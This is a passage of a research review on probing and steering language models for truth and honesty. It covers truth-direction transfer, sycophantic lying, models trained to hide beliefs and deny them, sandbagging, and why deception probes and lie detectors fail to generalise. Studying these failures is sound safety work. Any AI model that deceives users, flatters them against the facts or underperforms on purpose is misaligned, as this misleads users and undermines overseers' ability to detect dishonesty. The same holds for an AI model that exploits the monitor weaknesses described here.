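Ying and colleagues varied the meaning of "true" more than anyone else, using their FLEED statements and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth, a user asks for a fact and the statement appears as the model's reply, although the model didn't write it. For ethical truth, the user describes an action and the reply is "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". The probe therefore works on a verdict about the action, so the ethical examples are more like the other four kinds than one would expect from their labels.

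A probe trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth. This transfer is hard to explain if every kind has an entirely separate direction.

Shared wording could explain some of this transfer. Gemini made false statements by rewriting true ones, sometimes by adding "not" or "no", so its false statements of all four kinds probably contain more negations. The probes also average activations over every token in the reply, which probably makes them more sensitive to word choice. But the probes didn't fail on the ethical replies, as a probe that had learned to treat "not" as a sign of falsehood should, provided each verdict is correct about equally often.

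The statements are also easy, because Ying and colleagues asked Gemini for basic, widely known facts. A 70-billion-parameter model should know nearly all of them. They chose the layer and the type of probe by how well probes transferred among these same kinds of truth, which probably inflates the scores slightly. Results could be quite different for small models on harder questions.

### Comparing directions where the activations vary

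Most of the probes trained by Ying and colleagues have an ordinary cosine near zero with each other, even when they transfer almost perfectly. Their explanation is that ordinary cosine counts every coordinate equally, including thousands that hardly vary. They use a measure called Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

Cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B)).

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. The measure is the correlation between the probes' scores on those data, since the numerator is the scores' covariance and the two square roots are their standard deviations.

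For example, two probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0. Suppose the first coordinate has variance 9 in the test data, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The numerator is 9 − 1 = 8, and each square root is √(9 + 1) = √10, so the Mahalanobis cosine is 8/10 = 0.8. Both probes' scores depend mainly on the first coordinate because it varies more.

Now suppose that truth accounts for most of that variation. The true examples average √8 on the first coordinate and the false ones −√8, with variance 1 within each group, so the total variance is 9. Both probes then have a gap of 5.66 and a standard deviation of √2, which gives a d′ of 4. Their AUROC is Φ(2.83) = 0.998, so both are nearly perfect even though they are at right angles.

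Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 activations per token at each layer, but Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively vary along fewer than 200 dimensions. Two probes can put very different weights on the remaining dimensions with almost no effect on their scores. Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine predicts transfer AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

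The figure of 0.98 is less surprising than it looks because a probe trained on the test domain is nearly perfect there, so its scores can almost replace the labels. Any other probe whose scores correlate with those scores will also separate true from false. The calculation also requires a probe trained on the test domain, so it can't be used to predict transfer to a domain without labels.

It does undermine any argument for separate truths that rests on ordinary cosines, but not the transfer failures that Azizian and colleagues found, because they measured those directly. The Mahalanobis cosine would presumably also be low for pairs of tasks that don't transfer.

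### Erasing one kind of truth

Ying and colleagues looked for general and specific directions in the same activations by repeatedly finding a truth direction and removing it. They trained a probe on all their domains together, including several kinds of lying, and took its direction v, scaled to length 1. They then replaced each activation x with x − (x·v)v, which leaves nothing along v, and trained another probe on the result. The first five directions were all accurate across the domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test in which the model lies about insider trading.

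They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth. The paper's text and captions give different totals for the shared directions, from 14 to 22. Finally, they trained probes on one domain at a time. Most still worked well on their own domain but were near chance on the others, so the activations also contain directions useful for only one kind of truth.

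The five general directions may represent fewer than five general concepts. Logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from the mean difference, so removing that direction can leave part of the difference for the next probe to find. A single shared concept could therefore produce several directions.

In a second experiment, Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one kind of truth, then retrained the probes. LEACE changes activations as little as possible while preventing any linear probe from predicting a chosen label. On the erased kind, the AUROC dropped to about 0.5. Probes trained on the other kinds still separated their own true and false examples perfectly, but they now transferred to some kinds and failed on others, depending on both the erased kind and the training kind.

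If all five kinds of truth used the same direction, erasing one kind would have erased them all. The experiment rules that out, but it is only weak evidence about how far apart the directions are. If two directions have a cosine of 0.9, removing one by ordinary projection still leaves √(1 − 0.9²) = 44% of the gap along the other. That could be enough for near-perfect accuracy when true and false examples are initially far apart.

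Ying and colleagues also fitted a model in which every possible group of domains can have its own shared subspace. In this model, a probe trained on domain A works on domain B to the extent that it relies on subspaces shared by both, and erasing a third domain removes every subspace that includes that domain. The best fit gave most weight to subspaces shared by three to six domains. They say this mathematically validates their account, but that claim is too strong, because eight domains allow 255 groups and the model assumes that AUROCs are additive, which they aren't really. Partial sharing describes the results well, but the exact groups are probably not reliable.

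### A shared direction or a sum of separate ones

Ying and colleagues base their strongest claim for a general truth direction on a joint probe trained on all the domains. It does about as well on each domain as the best individual probe, including on sycophantic lying, which probes trained on the five kinds of truth mostly fail to detect. They conclude that the general direction exists and that narrower training fails to find it.

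But the joint probe was trained on labelled examples from every domain it is tested on, and a direction can fit many domains even if they have nothing in common. Suppose there are ten domains, each with its own coordinate, on which true examples average 3 and false ones −3. Every coordinate has variance 1 within each group, and the other nine are unrelated to truth in that domain. A probe that uses only the right coordinate has a d′ of 6 and is almost perfect. A probe that sums all ten coordinates has the same gap of 6 in every domain but a standard deviation of √10, so its d′ is 1.90 and its AUROC is Φ(1.34) = 0.91.

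The sum is a single direction that works on all ten domains, even though they share no notion of truth. It will do even better if each domain's examples barely vary on the other nine coordinates. But on an eleventh domain with its own coordinate, it does no better than chance (AUROC 0.5).

Azizian and colleagues added up the weights of their seven separate probes, and the combined probe did about as well as one trained on all seven datasets. This result is compatible with the seven directions being nearly at right angles, but it is equally compatible with one shared truth direction, because seven identical probes would add up to the same direction and lose nothing. Azizian and colleagues argue that the result confirms the directions are nearly at right angles, since overlapping directions would interfere with each other, but only opposing directions interfere.

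Performance on data left out of training is better evidence.

| Probes | What they were tested on | Left out of training | Result on what was left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azizian and colleagues | Models' own answers | One of seven datasets | Substantial drop on all seven |
| Liu and colleagues | Supplied answers | Three of 17 tasks | 69–70% accuracy |
| Cho and colleagues | Supplied answers | One dataset at a time | AUROC 0.73–0.91, excluding HaluEval |
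| Ying and colleagues, one kind of truth | Supplied statements | The other four kinds | Good transfer to all four |
| Ying and colleagues, all domains | Supplied statements and models' own replies | Nothing | Not tested |

Liu and colleagues' results also suggest how much joint fitting can inflate a probe's score. On XSum, logistic regression gained 26 points when the training data included XSum examples, probably because it learned to distinguish GPT-4's summaries from the original ones. Ying and colleagues also use logistic regression, with a very weak penalty on large weights, so their joint probe could easily learn such features for each domain.

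The joint probe probably combines a direction shared across kinds of truth with separate directions for the domains that don't transfer. Probes trained on one kind of truth transfer to others too well for the joint probe to be only a sum of unrelated directions, at least for simple facts in a large model. Ying and colleagues consider a similar possibility, because they found that the general direction was worse for steering than most of the specific ones. Training a joint probe on all domains but one and testing it on the one left out would show how much of its success comes from the shared direction.

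### Supplied falsehoods and the model's own mistakes

The table also shows that probes transfer better when researchers supply the true and false answers than when the models make their own mistakes. Poulis and colleagues treat the truth of a model's input and the correctness of its output as separate lines of research, and there is good reason to expect their results to differ.

If a researcher supplies "Berlin is the capital of France", the statement conflicts with something the model has learned, and a probe can detect the conflict. When a model answers a question itself, it usually gives the answer it rates most likely, so its wrong answers agree with what it has learned just as its right answers do. A probe that tracked only this agreement would score right and wrong answers the same, with an AUROC of 0.5. A probe can still use the model's confidence, but confidence may look different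 in a recalled name and in the last line of a calculation.

This would explain why Orgad and colleagues' transferred probes rarely beat the probability of the answer. Cho and colleagues found a similar pattern with supplied answers. On standard questions, their probes only matched measures of the model's uncertainty, but they did much better than those measures on TruthfulQA's misconceptions.

Who wrote the text seems to matter less than how the false answers arose. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that probes trained on one model's answers detected hallucinations in other models' answers almost as well, usually within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC of the same-model score. These probes are more flexible than ordinary ones because they also adjust the weights of the model that processes the text, but the result still suggests that a model can process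 another model's mistakes much as it does its own. Falsehoods written on purpose, such as Gemini's altered facts, may be easier to detect.

The form of the text matters too, even under a single labelling rule. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trains probes on RAGTruth to detect whether answers are faithful to a supplied text, then tests them on HaluEval. The AUROC was 0.84–0.94 on question answering, 0.68–0.80 on dialogue and 0.64–0.70 on summaries. Unfamiliar text can't be the whole explanation, because RAGTruth contains summaries but no dialogue, and the probes did no better on summaries than on dialogue. The high scores on question answering also need some caution because of HaluEval's difference in answer length.

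The most relevant test for an intervention is whether a direction learned from supplied statements transfers to a model's own mistakes, and the evidence that it does is modest so far. Bao and colleagues' best statement-trained probe still classified most of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong TriviaQA answers as true. Bhandari and colleagues trained on the models' own answers instead, but got only modest transfer to new question sets, even with their four-class labels. A direction learned from supplied answers may largely reflect whether a statement agrees with what the model has learned. Steering along it could help when the model has the right information but says something else, though there is little reason to expect it to correct an answer when the model has learned the wrong fact.

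## When truth differs from what the user says or expects

A model that has the right information can still give a wrong answer because the user prefers it or has asked for it. It helps to separate truth, belief and honesty when describing such cases. A statement is true if it fits the facts. The model believes the statement if it matches the position the model takes when it has no incentive to lie. The model is honest if it asserts only what it believes. The table applies these distinctions to answers about the capital of Australia, which is Canberra.

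| Model's answer | Answer it gives without pressure | True? | Believed? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | Canberra | yes | yes | yes |
| "Sydney" | Sydney | no | yes | yes |
| "Sydney", because the user prefers it | Canberra | no | no | no |
| "Canberra", because the user prefers it | Sydney | yes | no | no |
| "Sydney", in a role the user requested | Canberra | no | no | disputed |

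The last case is disputed because a model playing a role may not be asserting anything. The distinction between truth and honesty matters in practice. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests honesty separately from accuracy, reports that larger models are more accurate but not more honest. The usual truth datasets can't separate accuracy from honesty, or either one from what the user expects.

### A user who prefers another answer

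Ying and colleagues built their sycophantic-lying examples from science and mathematics questions in MMLU. They counted an answer as honest if it matched the one Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gave before it saw the user's preference. The user claims expertise, for instance as a physics professor at Stanford. If the model first chose A but answers D for a user who prefers D, the new answer counts as a lie. In the matching honest example, the same user asks the same question but prefers A, and the model answers A. The model agrees with the user in both examples, so a probe can't separate them by detecting agreement alone.

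Probes trained on the five kinds of truth were close to chance on the sycophantic lying examples, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on sycophantic lying scored above 0.95 on held-out examples of the same kind but only 0.60 on definitional truth. The activations do differ between sycophantic lies and truthful answers, but mostly not along the directions learned from plain statements. The joint probe works on both sycophantic lying and the five kinds of truth, but only after training on both.

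It is debatable whether these answers are lies. A professor's opinion is evidence, and it may have changed what the model believes. Some changes in answer may also be random. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a user's opinion sometimes moves a model's answer toward that opinion and sometimes away from it, so counting every change toward the user as sycophancy produces many false labels.

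To get cleaner examples, Ying and colleagues tried keeping only questions on which the model had been more than 50% confident, or only those it had first answered correctly. Both filters gave similar results. With the second filter, every "lie" is also a false answer, so a probe that tracked truth should have caught it whatever the model believed. The probes may have failed because an expert's endorsement changes how the model represents the answer, or because they learned from full sentences and the answer here is a letter. Testing them on the same questions without a user would help separate these explanations.

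### A request for falsehoods

The expectation-inverted dataset combines the request to pretend to be a dishonest person with true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell's collection. Because the user now expects falsehoods, Ying and colleagues label the false statements honest and the true ones lies. These labels record whether a statement fits the request. Calling the true statements lies is odd, though. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition, on which a lie is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false.

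The dataset can therefore be used to test whether a probe tracks truth or the user's expectations. A probe that tracked only truth would rank almost every pair the wrong way round and have an AUROC near 0, while one that tracked only the user's expectations would have an AUROC near 1. The probes trained on ordinary truth were again close to chance, so they tracked neither consistently.

In the reverse test, a probe trained on the expectation-inverted dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truth, where the user expects true statements. This means it ranked the false statement above the true one in about 72% of random pairs. It should have scored high if it had learned whether a statement meets the user's expectations, and near 0.5 if it had learned something unrelated to truth. The probe had evidently learned something that correlates with truth, but with the sign reversed because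 its training labels were reversed. It had also learned something else, since a purely reversed truth probe would score close to 0 on such easy statements.

The algebra for negated statements applies here too, and it shows why expectation alone doesn't explain both results. Let T and E be the directions for truth and for the user's expectation. They go together in ordinary data and are opposed in the inverted data, so the two mean-difference directions are proportional to T + E and E − T. Up to a positive factor, each probe's gap on the other dataset is

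(T + E)·(E − T) = |E|² − |T|².

The gap is the same in both directions of transfer, so both AUROCs should fall on the same side of 0.5, but they are about 0.55 and 0.28. The request to be dishonest probably changes the activations in other ways too, for example by making the model represent true and false statements differently.

### Before and after post-training

Ying and colleagues also compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the chat models that companies make from them through further training (post-training). They trained probes on all the kinds of truth except ethical truth and tested them on sycophantic lying. For the 70B Llama model, the AUROC was 0.74 in the base version and 0.62 in the chat version, and for the 8B model it was 0.74 and 0.59. Two Qwen models showed a similar difference, but only when the probes had a much stronger penalty on large weights.

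They suggest that post-training moves the representation of sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood, and that this may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The explanation is still a hypothesis, because post-training could reward agreement with users and change the representation as a side effect that causes none of the sycophancy. Testing it would require altering the representation and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. Even in the base models, an AUROC of 0.74 is too low for reliable detection.

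### The fact or the instructed answer

If a model is about to call a true statement false, a probe could be tracking either the statement's truth or the model's upcoming answer. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to judge statements "True" or "False" under a truthful prompt, a neutral prompt, or a deceptive prompt that told them to answer incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct mostly obeyed on simple affirmative statements, where its accuracy fell from 97% under the truthful prompt to 10% under the deceptive one. Other models complied less, and Mistral-7B still judged 92% of these statements correctly under the deceptive prompt.

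Long and colleagues then trained probes to predict the instructed answer from the activations just before the model's reply. The probes worked well under all three prompts, and their accuracy peaked around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B. The researchers argue that a single boundary predicts the answer under every prompt, and that the model therefore keeps its information about the fact and switches to the opposite word later.

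The experiment can't show this because a separate probe was trained for each prompt. Under the deceptive prompt, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the fact, so a probe trained on that prompt can predict the instructed answer either by reading the fact and reversing it or by reading the model's upcoming answer. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't support Ying and colleagues, who cite it as evidence that probes follow the instructed output instead of the truth. A better test would train a probe under the truthful prompt and apply it under the deceptive one without retraining. If the probe's scores were compared with the facts, an AUROC near 1 would mean the probe follows the fact, and an AUROC near 0 would mean it follows the upcoming answer.

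Long and colleagues also looked for a "flip" using sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Average feature values were nearly the same under the truthful and neutral prompts (cosine similarity above 0.95) but diverged sharply under the deceptive prompt, mainly in layers 10 to 16 of Llama.

But these averages cover true and false statements together. Suppose half the statements are true, with a truth coordinate of +1, and half are false, with −1. If the deceptive prompt swapped these coordinates, the average would still be 0. The shift in the averages must therefore come largely from something other than a swap, most likely the instruction to deceive. Detecting that instruction could be useful, but it does little to show whether a particular statement is true.

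A small role-playing test by Bürger and colleagues provides better evidence that facts can remain readable while a model lies. A classifier trained on plain statements still worked well in that test.

### Accuracy and resistance to pressure

Steering experiments compare truth and sycophancy more directly. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked two small models questions from TruthfulQA, then challenged each answer with a phrase such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They defined the sycophancy rate as the share of correct first answers that became incorrect. They trained probes to detect these reversals, then steered selected attention heads away from the sycophancy direction the probes found.

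| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B: sycophancy rate | Gemma-3-4B: second-answer accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B: sycophancy rate | Llama-3.2-3B: second-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 42.6% | 51.7% | 37.2% |
| Prompt to stay truthful | 40.7% | 48.1% | 37.5% | 48.2% |
| Random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% | 42.7% | 39.0% |
| Sycophancy direction | 34.4% | 53.6% | 25.0% | 49.3% |

Steering has a large effect on Llama, even though a random direction also lowers its sycophancy rate by 9 points. The effect on Gemma is less certain. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If that is the size, Gemma reversed 35 of 86 correct first answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it. More than half of its gain in second-answer accuracy would then come from correcting wrong first answers rather than keeping right ones. On MMLU, steering lowered the sycophancy rate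 from 52.0% to 44.4% for Gemma and from 63.9% to 58.8% for Llama, but a simple prompt did slightly better for Llama, at 58.3%.

Genadi and colleagues also steered Gemma along Li and colleagues' truthful direction. This made both the first and second answers more accurate but left the sycophancy rate almost unchanged. Steering along the sycophancy direction reduced reversals but raised first-answer accuracy only from 52.4% to 54.8%. A model can therefore become more accurate without becoming better at keeping a correct answer when challenged, even on the dataset used to find both directions.

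The two directions are partly related. Their average cosine similarity across attention heads is −0.22, and the top 32 heads for predicting each property overlap by 32%. Because the sycophancy direction points toward giving in, the negative cosine means that steering away from it also moves activations slightly in the truthful direction.

This experiment doesn't measure belief or honesty, since a model that abandons a correct answer may have been persuaded. Without steering, Gemma also corrected a wrong answer on 11% of questions after the same challenge, so it may sometimes treat the user's doubt as a reason to reconsider.

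### Detecting lies of different kinds

Several groups train probes on deceptive replies instead of on true and false statements, hoping to detect dishonesty directly. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold for flagging a reply, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies.

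Apollo's datasets cover role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). In five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on one of these datasets had mean AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from the same dataset. In 30 tests on a dataset other than the training one, the mean was 0.468. Probes trained on role-playing were systematically reversed on sandbagging, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273. The other 25 tests averaged about 0.52.

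These results don't show that deception probes fail in larger models. They are also weak evidence about how the small models represent their own lies, because Llama-3.3-70B generated all the replies. The labels record whether the large model was deceptive, and a 1B model given those replies may not have learned the relevant facts. The difference in format is another problem, since the role-playing replies are free-form dialogue and the sandbagging replies are multiple-choice answers. Even the smallest model's probe separated honest from deceptive sandbagging almost perfectly, which suggests the probe used some feature of the text. Still, reversals seem to be common. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* reports a statistically significant reversal on at least one new dataset for all five linear probes tested.

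#### Checking that the model believes otherwise

A fair test of a lie detector requires statements that the model believes are false. If researchers train a model to call the sky green, it may come to believe that, or it may learn the reply as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models trained to behave deceptively and found limited evidence that most of them held beliefs that contradicted what they said.

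They therefore trained 13 models that reveal a hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One model treats the user as female in its reasoning. It uses feminine word forms when the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. This separates honesty from truth, because the denial contradicts the model's belief and is therefore dishonest whatever the user's gender.

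They compared how well the same detectors worked on these models and on ordinary models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest replies that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
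| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo's probe scores still partly distinguish trained lies from honest replies (AUROC 0.75), but the probe's threshold no longer separates them. A language model that read the written reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

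Training isn't the only reason for the drop. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to produce the same denials about gender, Apollo's probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were still near chance. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted denials, so training could well explain its failure on the trained ones.

Hopkins and colleagues tested a wider range of lies in 12 settings, including sycophancy, sandbagging and false explanations of an answer. They first asked each question neutrally to establish what the model believed. They then fine-tuned Gemma-3 models on half the kinds of lie to say whether they had lied, and tested them on the other half. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds used in training but reached only 0.70–0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. This is possibly because some labels were wrong. A model playing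 a company spokesperson may hold different beliefs within the role, so its answers would be mislabelled as lies and a detector trained on them would learn to recognise the change of context.

### Interventions against dishonesty

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (2025), Anthropic compared honesty interventions on 32 models that were dishonest in different ways. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*, fine-tuning on honest replies to prompts that encourage deception raised average honesty from 27% to 52%, and adding suitable prompts raised it to 65%. Lie-detection probes and steering with an honesty direction both did worse than these simpler methods.

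Steering has worked better in other studies. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) spread steering across the layers, with strengths that follow a bell curve. This improved honesty on MASK in six of seven models, compared with both no steering and steering at a single layer. Glover, in *Caught and Corrected*, describes one mean-difference direction that both detects and reduces deception. It separated honest from deceptive replies within the same scenario with an AUROC of 0.84 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.92–0.97 for three larger models, though these scores don't show whether the detector would work on a different kind of deception. Steering with the same direction pushed models toward the truth even when the prompt ordered them to keep lying.

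OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* instead describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a separate confession stating where its answer fell short of its instructions. The confession can be honest even if the answer wasn't, so this training could help detect dishonest answers without making them more truthful.

Honesty scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to honesty. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models to be more honest and used Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, as a control. Alpaca also produced high honesty scores, though it wasn't designed to teach honesty. A version of Alpaca with answers from DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had little effect. The original Alpaca may therefore have raised the scores partly by giving the models non-Chinese political values.

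*Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are* (Africa and Pfau, 2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B on its own reasoning about the gender of blog authors, with correct conclusions in some runs and incorrect ones in others. Both reduced the Chinese government's framing in answers about censored topics by about 14 percentage points. A researcher who trained only on correct conclusions could easily have credited the improvement to honesty.

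Africa and Pfau then selected 34 persuasive arguments for the wrong gender. A probe on the activations recovered the right gender for 74% of these, although every written answer was wrong. They take this as a sign that the model knew the right answer. But the probe had learned from the writers' actual genders, so its success shows only that the activations contained clues to the right answer. The model may never have combined those clues into a belief. Training on the arguments had only weak effects on other honesty tests.

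## How truthfulness steering transfers to other datasets

Research on truthfulness steering largely builds on inference-time intervention (ITI), which Li and colleagues developed on TruthfulQA. Because that dataset mainly tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, they also tried ITI on three other datasets and saw modest gains. In later work, ITI helped models choose between supplied answers on new datasets, but in one set of tests it made the answers a model wrote itself less truthful.

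### How inference-time intervention works

ITI changes the output of individual attention heads. It works as follows.

1. Join every TruthfulQA question to each of its reference answers, which gives 5,918 pairs labelled true or false. Run the pairs through the model and record every head's output at the last token.
2. Train a separate linear probe on each head's outputs to predict the label.
3. Choose the K heads with the most accurate probes. For each one, compute the mean-difference direction θ and the standard deviation σ of the head's outputs along it.
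4. While the model writes an answer, add ασθ to the output of each chosen head at every new token, where α sets the strength.

In symbols, the attention step of layer l becomes

x_(l+1) = x_l + Σ_h Q_h(Att_h(P_h x_l) + α σ_h θ_h).

The matrix P_h maps a token's activations x_l into the smaller space where head h works, Att_h brings in information from earlier tokens, and Q_h maps the result back. θ_h is zero for all other heads. The added term doesn't depend on the question, so ITI amounts to adding one fixed vector at each affected layer.

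In LLaMA-7B, many probes did no better than guessing, while the best was 83.3% accurate on held-out pairs. That figure may be too high, because Li and colleagues seem to have split the data by pair rather than by question at this stage, and TruthfulQA often has several paraphrases of the same answer. They settled on K = 48 of about 1,000 heads and α = 15.

A strength of 15 shifts each chosen head's activation by 15σ. Because σ covers true and false answers together, the average true answer and the average false answer can't be more than about 2σ apart in any head, so the shift is at least seven times the distance between them. This pushes the activations well past the region where true answers normally lie, and a probe's accuracy is weak evidence of what happens there.

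The table shows the main results on TruthfulQA with and without ITI. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. The LLaMA-7B result comes from directions found with only 5% of the questions.

| Model | Truthful free answers | Truthfulness × informativeness | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 49.1% | 30.5% → 43.5% | 25.7% → 25.9% |
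| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 32.5% → 65.1% | 27.8% → 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 51.5% → 74.0% | 33.3% → 38.9% |

In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, steering along the mean difference raised truthfulness to 45.1%, compared with 36.3% for the probe's own weights and 32.3% for a random direction. A simpler method, showing the model a few example questions with true answers, did about as well as ITI, raising truthfulness to 49.5%. Adding ITI to that brought it to 53.5%.

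ITI also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. LLaMA-7B's loss rose from 2.16 to 2.48, so its perplexity (roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between at each step) rose from 8.7 to 11.9. Vicuna's perplexity about doubled. A change this large could plausibly cause some loss of factual recall on other datasets.

### Choosing between supplied answers

To test transfer, Li and colleagues kept the heads, directions and settings from TruthfulQA and applied them to LLaMA-7B on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MMLU. MMLU already has multiple-choice options, but for the other two datasets they prompted GPT-4 to write the most plausible-sounding false answer to each question. LLaMA-7B was scored as right if it gave the dataset's answer a higher probability than GPT-4's.

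*Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) repeats the tests on Natural Questions and TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B-Chat. It reports MC2, the true answer's share of the total probability that the model gives to the options. MC2 can rise when accuracy doesn't. For example, if the true answer's share goes from 10% to 40%, the model still gives the false answer a higher probability.

| Dataset | LLaMA-7B, accuracy | Llama-2-7B-Chat, MC2 |
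|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.6% → 51.3% | 49.5% → 56.5% |
| TriviaQA | 89.6% → 91.1% | 61.2% → 66.5% |
| MMLU | 35.7% → 40.2% | not tested |

All five scores improved, on two models and without new training data, which is fair evidence that the TruthfulQA direction captures something useful beyond TruthfulQA. The gain on Natural Questions is less impressive than it looks, though, because LLaMA-7B went from slightly below to slightly above the 50% expected from guessing between one true and one false option.

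The false options also resemble TruthfulQA's because GPT-4 wrote them to sound plausible, and many people find TruthfulQA's false answers plausible. A direction that steers a model away from plausible-sounding falsehoods could therefore do well on both without tracking truth more generally. The MMLU results don't rule this out, because exam writers also try to make wrong options tempting.

### Writing an answer

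Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared ITI with their own method, *TruthFlow*, which uses a small generative model to produce a different steering vector for each question. They used the Natural Questions and TriviaQA subsets that Li and colleagues had released, but had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write its own answers. They also tested on 10,000 questions from HaluEval. GPT-4 graded all the answers.

The informativeness figures below come from dividing their combined score by their truthfulness score.

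| Dataset | Truthful, no steering | Truthful, ITI | Truthful, TruthFlow | Informative, no steering | Informative, ITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 36.7% | 25.8% | 36.8% | 92% | 63% |
| Natural Questions | 57.8% | 49.2% | 58.0% | 87% | 77% |
| TriviaQA | 64.0% | 58.6% | 64.9% | 87% | 80% |

ITI made the answers less truthful and less informative on all three datasets, although it had raised the same model's truthfulness on TruthfulQA from 52.3% to 54.5%.

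Wang and colleagues argue that no single vector can correct the model's answers to every question. For each question, they subtracted the activations for a false answer from those for a true one, and found that the resulting vectors point in many directions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two answers also differ in wording and subject matter, so the individual vectors would point in different directions even if the model had one general truth direction. Averaging over many questions is meant to remove those other differences.

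### Why the results conflict

#### Ranking answers and producing them

Only the relative probabilities of the supplied answers matter when a model ranks them, but when it writes its own answer, the right one has to be more probable than everything else it could say. Suppose steering changes the probabilities of three possible answers as follows.

| Answer | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
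| Right answer | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| False answer supplied in the test | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Another wrong answer | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The model ranks the right answer above the supplied false one both before and after steering, and the MC2 score rises from 0.75 to 0.91. But if the model writes its most probable answer, it goes from right to wrong, because a different wrong answer is now the most probable. The MC2 score doesn't reflect this change because that answer isn't one of the options.

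Mistakes can also build up when the model writes an answer, because steering can change an early word and every later word depends on it. In a ranking test, the model only scores answers whose words are already fixed.

On TruthfulQA, inference-time intervention (ITI) raised the truthfulness of LLaMA-7B's written answers by 17.5 points but its multiple-choice accuracy by only 0.2 points. A large gain in one format therefore doesn't guarantee a similar gain in the other, even on the same questions.

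Still, steering doesn't always make free-form answers worse on new datasets. In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed how ITI selects its heads, then reused the heads selected on TruthfulQA for MQuAKE and CLUTRR without further tuning. MQuAKE has questions that require several facts, and CLUTRR is about working out family relationships. They report that clearly more answers exactly matched the reference with steering than without it.

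#### Grading uninformative answers

Some of the drop in truthfulness may come from the grading. For HaluEval, Wang and colleagues told GPT-4 to accept only correct answers, so a reply such as "I have no comment", which TruthfulQA counts as truthful, should count as untruthful. For the other two datasets, GPT-4 had to judge for itself any answer that matched neither reference answer.

Suppose the extra uninformative answers under ITI replaced right and wrong answers in proportion to their frequency, and GPT-4 marked all these extra answers untruthful. By a rough calculation, truthfulness would then fall by 10.9 points on HaluEval, 5.7 on Natural Questions and 4.2 on TriviaQA. The actual drops were 11.0, 8.6 and 5.5 points. A drop in how often the model gives informative answers could therefore explain most of the result, though we can't tell whether GPT-4 graded the uninformative answers this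 way.

#### Tuning by authors of a rival method

Wang and colleagues, who had an interest in showing that TruthFlow beats ITI, adjusted TruthFlow's strength for each new dataset. For Llama 3, they used 4.3 on TruthfulQA, 1.5 on Natural Questions, and 0.5 on HaluEval and TriviaQA. At the lower strengths, TruthFlow had almost no effect. On HaluEval, for instance, the gain was about 8 answers in 10,000. A method that barely changes the model will also do little harm, yet they describe this result as remarkable generalisation. The comparison was unfair if ITI ran at the strength chosen for TruthfulQA.

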